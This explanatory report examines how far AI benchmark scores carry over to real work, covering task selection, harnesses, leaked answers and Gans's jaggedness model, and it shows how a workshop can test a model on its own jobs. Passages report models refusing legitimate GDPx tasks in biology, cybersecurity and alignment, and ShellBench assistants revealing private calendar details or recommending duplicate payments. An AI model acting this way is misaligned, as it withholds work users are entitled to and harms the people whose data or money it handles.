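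The maths average comes from people with expert ability. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would look further ahead in maths, and the index would almost certainly be higher, although neither model would have changed. With only two tasks, the example illustrates the method but doesn't measure either model's overall unevenness.

The human standard can't explain why a model answers one question correctly but fails a close variant, because that inconsistency is present without any comparison to people. The standard also matters little to someone who has to rely on the model. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) notes that a model can be very good on average and still be difficult to use if its weak spots are hard to predict.

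### Which explanation fits which failure

**CAD models.** Scarce training data is the best-supported explanation here. After training on BenchCAD's families of parts, a small model improved enormously on those families and much less on families it had not practised. The encoder may add to the problem when the request is a picture, but the evidence is only suggestive. Missing tools explain why some programs crash, but they hardly explain why parts have the wrong shape. Companies may have made rapid progress during 2026 by training models with automatic grading, since a program can compare two solids, but this is a guess.

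Reliance on familiar patterns is the explanation that best fits models' errors in describing unusual code, because the wrong descriptions so often match the standard algorithm. The gap between a model's ability to produce work and its ability to evaluate it may explain why a model misses errors when checking its own documentation. Sun and colleagues tested only mathematics, so applying their finding to code documentation is an extrapolation.

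**Wordplay.** Familiar patterns are also a better explanation for the false puns than lost sound, since models invented puns even where sound played no part. Lost sound remains a plausible explanation for some of the puns that models fail to complete. The automatic-grading explanation would predict the success with crosswords, because a crossword has one correct answer and an explanation of a joke does not. But the models that solved the crosswords were also much newer than most of those that failed on puns, which could explain the difference without grading.

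When a model fails at an elementary text task, such as swapping letters in a word, too little reasoning or a missing tool is often enough to explain the failure. Failures on pictures are harder to explain. If a model miscounts the mugs in a picture, the encoder may have lost a detail, few training pictures may have come with an exact count, or the model may have had the information in a form it could not use.

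An experiment could separate these three causes. Researchers would generate pictures of mugs by computer, so they knew the position of every mug and wisp of steam, and give a model the same scene once as a picture and once as a written list. If the model failed only on the picture, they would train a simple classifier to detect the steam from the encoder's output. If the classifier also failed, that would suggest the encoder had lost the information. Otherwise, they could train the model on many more pictures labeled with the correct counts and see whether the errors went away.

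## Why a benchmark score may not carry over to real work

Claude Sonnet 5.5 leads two tests of professional work. Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* reports that it scores 75.5% on APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from investment banking, corporate law and management consulting. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* reports that it passes only 10.8% of its attempts at 50 tax assignments, where a pass requires 95% of the rubric.

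Two scores for the same model may both be sound, but a tax adviser who knew only the higher one would expect far too much of the model. For a score to carry over, the test has to resemble the work in its tasks, wording, standard for a good result, software and number of tries allowed. The test answers must also not have leaked to the model, and someone has to notice the errors it still makes.

### Tests built from paid and everyday work

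Some researchers try to narrow the gap by testing models on work that people need done anyway.

In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, which tests AI agents (models that use tools over many steps) on real projects that clients had paid freelancers to complete. People judge whether the agent's result is at least as good as the freelancer's. *Agents' Last Exam* (Sun, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports that the index has about 250 projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, each of which takes a person hours or days.

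For their own test, Sun and colleagues asked more than 250 experts for projects they had already finished and turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. An agent works on a virtual computer with professional software, and in most cases a program compares the agent's files with the expert's. Some faults bring the score to zero. For example, a tool path for a milling machine scores zero if the tool would collide with something, even if the surface would be accurate.

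For *ShellBench*, Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026) grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by topic and had developers write 100 tasks based on common ones. A typical task has a 43-word request and a folder of 188 files, such as emails, receipts and calendar entries. Some files are out of date, and some emails are phishing attempts. Twelve models ran in five harnesses at three levels of reasoning, with three attempts each, for a total of 53,100 graded runs.

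The GDPx benchmark deliberately covers a narrower range of work. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) chose fields such as chip design and trading, where they expect customers to pay for the strongest models, and left out government, real estate and insurance. The tasks come from 14 specialist companies, according to SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*.

| Test | What counts as success | Earlier best | Newest best |
|---|---|---|---|
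| Remote Labor Index | As good as the professional's work | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Agents' Last Exam | Full marks | 24.0%, GPT-5.5 (June 2026) | 45.9%, Gemini 4 Carbon (version 1.1) |
| ShellBench | Every requirement met | none | 62.5%, GPT-6 Astra (November 2026) |
| GDPx | Depends on the field | 12%, Claude Opus 5.5 (early November 2026) | 19.3%, GPT-6.2 Astra (late November 2026) |

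Anthropic published the 41.3% score, along with scores of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. The newest result for Agents' Last Exam comes from Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, which has 122 public tasks, fewer than the original public set. The change of tasks may explain some of the rise from 24.0%.

A different model leads each test, partly because the tests did not cover the same models. ShellBench did not include GPT-6.2 Astra, for example.

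### Which tasks the test contains

GPT-5.5, running in OpenAI's coding harness Codex, solved 82% of Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of tasks that an agent does by typing commands. Sun and colleagues ran the same model in the same harness on 105 of their professional tasks that can also be done with commands, and it passed 23.3%. The interface was similar, but the professional tasks were longer and harder.

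The tasks also needed specialist knowledge. Sun and colleagues attributed about three quarters of Claude Opus 4.7's failures to misunderstanding the task or taking the wrong approach. The agent often wrote a quick script where an expert would have used the software made for the job. A test of typing commands gives little evidence of whether a model knows which software to use.

Web tasks show a similar difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6, an older model, completed 33% of everyday tasks on live websites, according to Neurohive's *ClawBench*. Agents scored 65–75% on traditional benchmarks, most of which use static copies of websites.

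Selection can also make a test harder than ordinary work. Reviewers for the science edition of Terminal-Bench rejected tasks that leading systems already solved easily, and only 70 of 920 proposals were accepted. ShellBench's reviewers tested draft tasks on two models and took the tasks' difficulty into account, and most of the finished tasks contain a complication such as conflicting records. Astra's failure rate on ordinary requests is therefore probably lower than its 62.5% score suggests, as with the questions on Humanity's First Exam.

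*ReLE* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a much larger comparison, tested 304 models in Chinese and also found that 41% did well on standard benchmarks but poorly on niche professional tasks. These models averaged 73.2 on C-Eval, a widely used Chinese exam, and 48.5 on the niche tasks.

Fang and colleagues call this pattern overfitting to popular benchmarks, but the niche tasks may simply be harder. The two averages also cover only models that show the pattern, so the gap for a typical model is probably smaller than 25 points.

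### How the request is worded

A benchmark usually puts each question in one fixed form, while users phrase their requests in many ways, and the phrasing can change a model's answer. GPT-5.1, for instance, rejected many more false puns when asked whether a caption was *not* a pun.

The required answer format can even reverse a ranking. In ReLE's tests of tool use, models specialised for agent work averaged 74.8 and commercial general-purpose models averaged 62.4. Fang and colleagues attribute the gap mainly to format. The specialised models had been trained on the exact notation the test uses for tool calls, while the general models often lost marks for writing too much or not using that notation.

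A company whose software uses that notation would see the same advantage, but the general models could well do better with software that accepts another format.

### What counts as a pass

In one ShellBench task, the assistant has to choose a restaurant for a group dinner. A saved listing shows one restaurant as open, but according to an email, it is closed for a private event that evening. Another has a free table, but at its more distant branch. The assistant has to find a place that everyone can reach, afford and eat at. It also has to name the files that support its choice.

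The assistant chose the right restaurant in 522 of 531 attempts (98%), which is enough for someone who just wants to book a table. Only 152 attempts (29%) met every requirement, as someone who has to justify the choice to an employer would need. Another 331 failed solely because the answer didn't name the required files. ShellBench counts only those 152 attempts as successes, so a correct recommendation without its sources gets the same mark as a recommendation for a closed restaurant.

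Partial credit can raise a model's score well above the share of tasks it completes. Gemini 4 Carbon completed 45.9% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam but had an average score of 77.4%. Since completed tasks count as 100%, the unfinished ones must have averaged about 58%. A storyboard with that score may be a useful start, but a financial model with the same score could take longer to repair than to rebuild.

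Reports don't always specify which kind of score they give. Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra with a pass rate of 42.6% and an average score of 73.1%. Vellum, an AI software company, repeats a third figure, 59.3%, from OpenAI's announcement and labels it only "score". The figures may also come from different versions of the test, so a reader cannot tell whether they are consistent.

Refusals lower the GDPx scores of Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which safety filters sometimes block. Kan and colleagues therefore publish a second ranking that leaves out cybersecurity, biology and alignment (research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals) and gives partial credit in law and finance. The main ranking is more relevant to a biology laboratory, which would encounter the same refusals, than to a chip designer, who can ignore most of them.

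### Leaked answers

A model can score well on a test because it has seen the answers. They may have been in its training data, or an agent may find them on the web during the test.

Search engines have indexed copies of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, so agents that search the web without a filter may get inflated scores, as Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* warns. The leaderboard marks the agents for which some kind of filtering is mentioned.

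The possible effect of training data is clearest in computer security, where people publish detailed accounts of old vulnerabilities. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* notes that Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark, but 39% on a benchmark rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities. Some of the 61-point drop may be due to Astra having seen solutions to the old vulnerabilities in its training data, but the new vulnerabilities may also be harder to exploit.

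Comparing a model's scores on public and private questions of the same kind gives a better estimate. Fang and colleagues wrote 5,000 new questions and kept them off the internet. They flag any model whose scores on the public and private questions differ by more than 15%.

Other test makers keep most of their tasks secret. Sun and colleagues released only about a tenth of theirs, and they hide the folder with the expert's solution from the agent while it works. Artificial Analysis (2026), which ranks models by a combined index, announced in October that 60% of the index now relies on private tests or answers. But outsiders can't check a private answer key for the kinds of error that experts found in the physics benchmarks.

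### The harness and the number of attempts

GPT-6 Astra has two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of interactive environments with unstated rules. With the standard harness, which lets the model carry forward its own notes, it scored 62.7% at its maximum reasoning setting. With a harness that also preserves the model's internal reasoning between requests, it scored 99.9% at a lower setting, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The higher score is therefore a poor guide to how the model will perform in software that discards that reasoning.

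On everyday tasks, the harness made much less difference on average. The mean scores of ShellBench's five harnesses ranged only from 42.9% for Claude Code to 45.2% for OpenClaw. (The OpenClaw Foundation led the study, but its harness beat the runner-up, Pi, by just 0.01 points.) For individual models, the effect was larger:

| Model | Pi | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% |
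| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.6% | 53.2% |

Astra has a higher overall score than Fable, but a company that uses Claude Code would get better results from Fable. The overall scores of Astra, Fable and Sol also differ very little. Sol averages 61.4%, 1.1 points below Astra, at about a sixth of the estimated cost per attempt. Koc and colleagues estimate that 100 attempts with Astra cost $91 more than with Sol and produce about one more success.

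Sol also graded 90 of the 100 tasks, including its own attempts. It agreed with human graders on 89.9% of the individual decisions they checked, but a slight bias could change the order of three models with such close scores.

Astra's 62.5% is its success rate on a single attempt. When it attempted the same task three times, all three attempts succeeded in 48.8% of cases, results were mixed in 26.3%, and all three failed in 24.9% (so at least one succeeded in 75.1%). If Astra had had a 62.5% chance of success on every task, all three attempts would have succeeded only 24% of the time (0.625³).

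The errors are thus concentrated on certain tasks, as on Humanity's First Exam, but more than a quarter of the results vary between attempts. Some of that inconsistency may come from the judge rather than Astra. Koc (2026), in *Introducing ShellBench, the benchmark for real-world tasks*, points out that the judge graded each run only once. In a separate check, the judge graded 40 unchanged answers repeatedly and gave six of them both a pass and a fail.

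### Errors that look like success

ShellBench also checks whether the assistant avoided harmful or forbidden steps. Across all twelve models, 15.7% of attempts failed at least one of these safety checks. GPT-6 Astra had the lowest failure rate, at 9.4%.

A user who checks only whether the task was done will miss some of these failures. In one task, a private calendar entry helps the assistant choose a clinic appointment, but the assistant must not mention the entry in its reply. It can choose the right appointment and still reveal something private. Of the 26,151 attempts that met every requirement for correctness, 2,589 (about one in ten) failed a safety check.

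Other failures would cost money. In a task about freight bills, 214 of 531 attempts recommended a duplicate or incorrect payment.

The 15.7% figure probably overstates how often the assistants did something harmful. One check requires a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, and an answer fails even if it only leaves out the pickup. Of 531 attempts, 422 failed this check. Human graders also confirmed only ten of the 17 safety failures in their sample, although they agreed with nearly all the passes.

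### The value of knowing where the errors are

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans uses a simple mathematical model to work out how much users lose when they can't tell which answers to trust.

Every possible task is a point on a line, and neighbouring tasks have similar answers. The AI knows the correct answer at points scattered at random along the line and estimates the answers in between. Its expected squared error at a task is

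σ² = ab / (a + b),

where a and b are the distances to the nearest known point on either side. The error is zero at a known point and largest halfway between two of them.

Coverage, λ, is the average number of known points per unit of length. Tolerance, q, is the squared error at which using the AI's answer is no better than not using it. High-stakes tasks have a low q. The benefit of using the AI for a task is 1 − σ²/q, so a perfect answer is worth 1 and a bad enough answer has negative value.

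Averaged over all tasks, the squared error is 1/(3λ). Gans combines coverage and tolerance in a reliability ratio, R = 3λq, which is the tolerance divided by the average error. Someone who can't see where the errors are has to use the AI for everything or not at all. Using it for everything brings an average benefit of 1 − 1/R, which is positive only if R is above 1. Someone who can see the expected error at each task uses the AI only where it helps. Gans's formulas give these average benefits per task:

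| Reliability ratio R | Using the AI for every task | Using it only where it helps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −1.00 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.34 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

At R = 1, the AI is worth nothing to the first user. The second user, who has the same AI with the same average error, gives it about 61% of the tasks and gains a third of what perfect answers to all of them would be worth. At R = 2, seeing the errors gives almost no advantage, because the AI is good enough to use without seeing them.

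Gans also explains why users may meet more errors than an average suggests. If a bridge's pillars are alternately 2 m and 8 m apart, the average gap is 5 m. But someone crossing the bridge spends 80% of the way over the long gaps, so the average gap they experience is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 m. Doubling the number of pillars could shorten the gaps to 1 m and 4 m, but 80% of the walk would still be over the long ones. Similarly, a model can improve everywhere and remain just as uneven.

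A benchmark's average score overstates how well an AI will do on a user's work when the test draws too heavily on areas where the AI is strong, as a test built from popular exam subjects might. If the test's tasks are a fair sample of that work, the average is accurate, because areas where the AI is weak appear as often as they do in practice.

Gans's model is theoretical. Nobody knows λ for Claude or GPT, and no real user sees the exact expected error of an answer. The consultants who reached the wrong conclusion in 2023 by following GPT-4 were more like Gans's first user than his second.

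### How much a general score predicts

Benchmark scores still have some use, because models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. If this tendency is strong, a single underlying factor, often called general capability, can predict much of a model's performance on a test it has not been given.

Fang and colleagues found signs of such a factor in two older Chinese benchmarks, C-Eval and CLUE. When they changed how much each subject counted, a model's rank moved by only about five places on average. ShellBench also supports the idea, because the choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation in scores between combinations of model and harness. Strong models therefore generally stay strong when the harness changes.

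On ReLE's own tests, which separate subjects more finely, the factor looks weaker. The same kind of reweighting moved models by an average of 11.4 places, and Gemini 3 Pro fell from first to twelfth. Scores in different professional fields had correlations of 0.54 to 0.61, but the correlation between professional and general scores was only 0.26. (A correlation of 1 means that one score predicts the other perfectly, and 0 means that it doesn't help at all.)

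With a correlation of r, knowing one score reduces the typical error in predicting the other by 1 − √(1 − r²):

| Correlation | Reduction in prediction error |
|---|---|
| 0.26 | 3% |
| 0.6 | 20% |
| 0.9 | 56% |

Fang and colleagues could therefore infer almost nothing about a model's professional score from its general score, though its score in a related profession helped somewhat. Tests of abstract reasoning may be no better a guide. In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) found that people comparing models directly did not necessarily prefer those with higher scores on the ARC-AGI puzzles.

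Six models appear on both ShellBench and the newer leaderboard for Agents' Last Exam. The correlation between their scores is about 0.53, though six models are too few for a firm estimate. Kimi K3.1 Pro ranks second on Agents' Last Exam but tenth of twelve on ShellBench. The difference in tasks may not be the only reason for this gap, because the model ran in different harnesses on the two tests and ShellBench averages over low and high reasoning settings.

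Correlations also depend on which models are compared. ShellBench's scores range from 18.8% to 62.5%, so wide a range that almost any test will rank the weakest models below the strongest. The choice of model accounts for 95.7% of the variation across all its models, but 65.6% among the top five. A general score is therefore good evidence for choosing GPT-6 Astra over the much weaker GPT-6 Luna, but poor evidence for choosing between Astra and Claude Fable 5.2.

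Even a perfect correlation would predict only which model does better, not how often it succeeds. Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranks first on both APEX-Agents and the tax test, so a tax adviser could have used either ranking to choose the right model. But the adviser could not have told from the ranking or the 75.5% score that nearly nine in ten of the model's attempts at tax work fall short.

The best reason not to rely on old failures is that scores on work-based tests are rising quickly. The top score rose from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months on the Remote Labor Index, and from 12% to 19.3% in less than a month on GDPx. The projects in these tests resemble paid work much more closely than exam questions do, so the improvement is unlikely to be limited to exams. Anyone who rejected AI for a freelance job in 2025 has good reason to try it again.

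The rise is weaker evidence of how a model would do on any particular job. Claude Fable 5.2 still falls short of the professional on 58.7% of the projects, and the index covers only 14 of the 55 industries in Agents' Last Exam. A client with a single project can't tell from the 41.3% score whether Fable would do it well.

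## Testing a model on your own task

The surest way to find out whether a model can do a job is to try it on past examples of that job. Suppose a workshop receives requests for mounting brackets by email and wants a model to turn them into CAD files. No published score shows how many of those files it could use, but a test with old requests can. The test has five steps:

1. Find out whether reported failures are still current.
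2. Write the acceptance check, the test that decides whether a result is good enough to use.
3. Collect real cases, including rare and awkward ones.
4. Run each case several times in the harness that the workshop will use.
5. Record how each failure happened and whether a reviewer would have noticed it.

### Finding out whether a failure is current

*Current Limitations of LLMs*, a blog post from July 2026, lists spatial reasoning among the weaknesses of language models. Part of its evidence is that GPT-5.6 Sol scored under 10% on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games with unstated rules. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the same benchmark.

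Both the model and the harness had changed between these scores. *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, an article from the technology news site TNW, points out that Sol scored 7.8% and Astra 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, while Astra's 99.9% came from the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's reasoning between requests. TNW had made the misleading comparison in its own launch coverage.

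OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains why the harness matters. After every move, the standard harness discarded Sol's private reasoning, so the model had to work out the game again from a list of past moves and brief notes. When the record grew beyond 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old material instead of deleting it, Sol's score on the public games almost tripled.

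*Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a harness called Schema. It has the model write each game's rules as a program, compare the program's predictions with what happens, and use the program to plan.

| Model | Harness | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
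| GPT-5.6 Sol | Reasoning kept, old material summarised | Public | 38.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Schema | Public | 95.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |

Either a newer model in the old harness or a better harness around the old model removed most of the failure. The Schema result is somewhat inflated, because when a game scored below 80, Zeng and colleagues reran it at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better score.

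Scores on the public games aren't interchangeable with scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish. ARC Prize considers the public games harder, yet Sol scored higher on them. The scores compare the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed, so they don't show the share of games solved. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48%.

A model can still fail in one set-up after it has stopped failing in another. In December, Faisal reported that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with the adapter but 70.3% in the standard harness. Cheaper models may not have improved at all. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7% and Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model from October, at only 2.8%. The list doesn't name the harness, but a difference in harness is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the workshop reads that "Claude" can now do something,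 it should check which Claude model was tested.

The benchmark may also have changed. BenchCAD's maintainers replaced their test with a harder one after scores rose sharply. ARC Prize plans to release ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, and low scores on it won't mean models have become worse.

A published score is worth recording with its date and settings, because companies sometimes revise scores. TNW cites a Fortune investigation that found five altered figures in OpenAI's launch post for Astra. One of them, Sol's score on a hacking benchmark, had risen from 5.5% to 11.5%. The higher figure reflected a reasoning level that OpenAI doesn't sell.

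### Rerunning the failure with fresh variants

If a reported failure seems to have disappeared, the workshop should repeat the original example and then try new versions of it. A commenter on the July post argued that AI companies train for any test that becomes well known, so success on it stops being a sign of wider ability. The post's author replied that models learn to solve the whole category of problem. Trying new versions can show who is right about a particular task.

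Suppose someone reported that a model put a hole 2 mm out of place in an 80 mm block. To test a fix, a workshop could change the size of the block, measure the hole from a different edge, or reword the request. If the model gets only the published example right, the fix doesn't generalise.

It also helps to run the older model, if it is still available, on the new versions. If the older model passes them too, they were probably easier than the original, so the newer model's success on them isn't evidence that anything was fixed.

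### Writing the acceptance check

For the brackets, the check could require that:

- the outer dimensions are within 0.1 mm of those in the request
- every hole has the right diameter and is within 0.1 mm of the right position
- the part is a single watertight solid
- the model asks a question if a dimension is missing or two dimensions conflict

A program can measure the first three. For the last, someone has to read the requests beforehand and mark the ones that need a question.

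The workshop should write the check before seeing any results, because a reviewer looking at a neat bracket can decide that a slightly misplaced hole is close enough. It should also fix the settings and the number of runs in advance. TNW quotes two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, who use the word "benchmaxxing" for rerunning a test under different conditions until the score improves.

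The workshop could do this by accident if someone reruns every failure once. A model that gets each bracket right 80% of the time would then appear to succeed 96% of the time (1 − 0.2²). That figure is fair only if the workshop will also recognise and rerun failures in its daily work.

The check also needs testing. The workshop can apply it to brackets already sold without complaints, then to copies with deliberate faults, such as a hole that is missing or 2 mm out of place. If the check rejects a good bracket or accepts a faulty one, the workshop should fix the check before testing the model.

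When a result is hard to measure, as with a product description, a person can judge whether the model's version is at least as good as a professional's. The Remote Labor Index uses this standard. The judge shouldn't know who or what produced each version.

### Collecting cases

A random sample of last year's requests will contain common kinds of bracket about as often as they occur in practice. It may miss rare requests, so the workshop should add some on purpose. It could include a request with dimensions in inches, one with a sketch that contradicts the email, one for a thread too fine to print, and one that the workshop would normally turn down.

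The test cases should also take as long as the real work. *Current Limitations of LLMs* cites measurements by METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI systems can complete. Anthropic's Claude Mythos succeeded on 99% of tasks that take four minutes, 80% of those that take about three hours, and 50% of those that take about 17 hours. So success with simple brackets is weak evidence that a model can handle a whole machine frame.

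The workshop should report the random and the added cases separately. Suppose the model fails one of 40 random requests (2.5%) and four of ten added awkward ones (40%). The combined failure rate is 10%. But if awkward requests make up 5% of the real work and the random sample contained none, a better estimate is 0.95 × 2.5% + 0.05 × 40%, or about 4.4%.

### Running each case in the right harness

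ARC Prize reports results from two harnesses because they measure different things. The standard harness compares models under the same conditions, and ARC Prize defended it for that reason after OpenAI published its own higher scores, according to The Decoder. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with features designed by its maker.

The workshop should run the test in its own software, with the same instructions, tools and reasoning setting that it will use later. ARC Prize reports that Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard harness ranged from 17.5% at the low setting to 62.7% at the maximum. With the Provider Adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, even with reasoning switched off. A lower reasoning setting can therefore have little effect on the score in one harness and greatly reduce it in another. It may not save money either, since the low setting cost more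 than the maximum in both harnesses.

ARC Prize ran each combination only once, so differences of a point or two may be due to chance. For its own test, the workshop should run each case several times, in a new session each time so that earlier answers can't influence later ones. If the model makes a mistake in one run out of five, a single run has a 20% chance of revealing it, while five runs have a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵).

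The results should stay grouped by case, so that the workshop can tell scattered slips from repeated failures on the same few brackets.

### Recording what went wrong

For each failure, the workshop should write down what happened and who would have noticed. A failure that stops the program delays the workshop by a few minutes, but an unnoticed one can end with a customer receiving a useless part.

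| Failure | Who would notice | What could help |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | The software | Return the error message to the model |
| A hole is missing | Anyone who compares the part with the request | Look at every part |
| A hole is 2 mm out of place | Someone who measures it | Measure every hole with a program |
| The model guessed a missing dimension | Perhaps only the customer | Mark incomplete requests before the model sees them |

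Once people know about a fault, they are poor judges of whether they would have noticed it. A fairer method is to mix faulty brackets in with good ones, give them to the person who will do the checking, and count how many faults that person finds.

The records of a run can also show why it failed. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize reviewed 160 game replays along with the models' reasoning. OpenAI says this analysis prompted it to examine Sol's attempts. It found that the harness was discarding the model's reasoning, which it could not have learned from Sol's score alone.

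### How many cases are enough

A model that passes every case in a test may still fail sometimes. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it passes n independent cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the failure rate at which this chance is 5%. For small p, it is approximately

p = 3 / n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. With no failures in 50 cases, the upper bound is 6%. With none in 300, it is 1%.

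The true failure rate may be far below the bound, but the test can't show that. If the workshop can tolerate at most one faulty bracket in a hundred, 50 successes in a row aren't enough to show that the model meets that limit. One failure among the 50 raises the bound to about 9%, and two raise it to about 12%.

Repeated runs add less than new cases, because a model that gets a bracket right once will probably get the same bracket right again. A standard formula estimates how many independent cases a test is worth:

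effective cases = nk / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of cases, k is the number of runs per case, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same case. If runs are independent, ρ is 0 and each run adds as much information as a new case. If all runs of a case always agree, ρ is 1 and repeating a case adds no information.

GPT-6 Astra's 62.5% success rate on ShellBench, with mixed results on 26.3% of tasks over three attempts, implies a ρ of about 0.63. With the same ρ, the workshop could divide 300 runs in several ways:

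| Cases | Runs per case | Effective cases | Upper bound with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1 | 300 | 1% |
| 100 | 3 | 133 | 2.3% |
| 50 | 6 | 73 | 4.1% |
| 10 | 30 | 16 | 19% |

These bounds are approximate, and ρ will differ for other tasks. You can't estimate ρ from a test without failures, so the cautious choice is to count cases rather than runs. Running each case a few times is still useful because it shows how consistent the model is.

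Variants of one case have the same problem. Fifty brackets that differ only in the diameter of one hole are closer to one case than to fifty. The bound also doesn't apply to kinds of work missing from the test. If every request used millimetres, 300 successes are no evidence about how the model handles requests in inches.

### Working out whether the model saves time

Suppose the workshop has 100 brackets to design. Each takes 30 minutes by hand, or 3,000 minutes in total. The model gets 90% of them right. Checking a result takes three minutes, and redoing a faulty one takes 40.

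If the checks catch every fault, the workshop spends 300 minutes on checking and 400 on redoing ten brackets, a total of 700 minutes. This is less than a quarter of the time the work would take by hand. The table compares this with two less favourable cases.

| Method | Checking | Redoing | Total | Faulty brackets delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | – | – | 3,000 min | 0 (assumed) |
| Model, 3-minute check that catches every fault | 300 min | 400 min | 700 min | 0 |
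| Model, 3-minute check that catches 60% of faults | 300 min | 240 min | 540 min | 4 |
| Model, 20-minute check that catches every fault | 2,000 min | 400 min | 2,400 min | 0 |

The weak check takes the least total time only because nobody redoes the four faulty brackets it misses. It saves 160 minutes compared with the check that catches everything, or 40 minutes for each faulty bracket delivered. It is the better choice only if dealing with a faulty delivery takes the workshop less than 40 minutes, which is unlikely once a customer has to send a part back.

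The time needed for checking matters more here than the model's accuracy. Halving the failure rate from 10% to 5% would save 200 minutes, while cutting the check from 20 minutes to three saves 1,700. In general, if the checks catch every fault, the model saves time as long as

checking time + failure rate × redoing time < time by hand.

With a three-minute check, a model can be worth using even if it fails up to 67.5% of the time. With a 20-minute check, the limit is 25%. The three-minute check is realistic for brackets if a program measures the holes. Documentation of an unusual algorithm is more likely to need the 20-minute check, since the reviewer has to read the code.

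The workshop might have a model do the checking. *Current Limitations of LLMs* calculates that if a model makes mistakes 10% of the time, a second pass of equal accuracy will find 90% of them and reduce the error rate to about 1%. The post adds that this doesn't always work. The calculation assumes that the second pass is as likely to catch the model's own mistakes as any others, but a model that misread a sketch may well misread it again. A round-trip check on documentation can miss an error for the same reason when one model does every step. The workshop can measure what share of mistakes the checking model catches by giving it the same planted faults as the human reviewer.

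### Reporting many tasks at once

If the workshop tests a model on several kinds of work, it can use the profile and index of Morris and colleagues to present the results together.

The tester begins by choosing what to compare. Morris and colleagues suggest three types of list:

- Cognitive abilities, such as memory and reasoning, fit into ten to twenty categories, but a good score on one may not carry over to practical work.
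- Practical skills, such as writing or programming, are easier for users to interpret. One official European list has about 14,000 of them, though, so any short selection is partly arbitrary.
- Deployed impacts are based on what people actually use models for, which changes over time.

For each task, the tester then compares the model's score x with the average μ and standard deviation σ of a group of people:

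z = (x − μ) / σ

To prevent one extreme result from dominating, Morris and colleagues limit z to a range from −C to C, for example with C = 3. The list of these values is the jaggedness profile. The jaggedness index J is their standard deviation:

J = √( (1/N) Σ (z − z̄)² ),

where N is the number of tasks and z̄ is the average of the limited z values. In this invented example, the model scores 90% on all four of the workshop's tasks.

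| Task | Staff average | Standard deviation | Model | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling brackets | 92% | 4 points | 90% | −0.5 |
| Answering customers | 80% | 10 points | 90% | 1 |
| Documenting scripts | 70% | 10 points | 90% | 2 |
| Counting parts in photographs | 98% | 1 point | 90% | −8, limited to −3 |

The profile shows that the model is much worse than the staff at counting parts, which you couldn't tell from the model's scores alone, since all four are 90%. The index is 1.88 despite those equal scores.

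The index is less useful for deciding what to do, partly because a model that is equally bad at everything has an index of 0. It also doesn't reliably reflect improvement. If the model's score for counting parts rises to 94%, its z becomes −4, which the limit still turns into −3, so the index doesn't change. If its score for documentation rises to 100% instead, the index goes up to 2.19, although the model hasn't become worse at any task.

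Morris and colleagues also track how the index changes between models. It fell from Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3 Pro, while the average z rose from 0.49 to 1.38. Readers need both the index and the average z, since the index would also fall if a model lost its strengths.

Neither the profile nor the index accounts for how much an error costs or how easily a reviewer would notice it. Both also require human scores, and calculating the standard deviations requires several employees to do the same cases, which a workshop with two designers can't do meaningfully. The workshop can still list each task's failure rate, the upper bound, the checking time and the share of faults that the checks catch.
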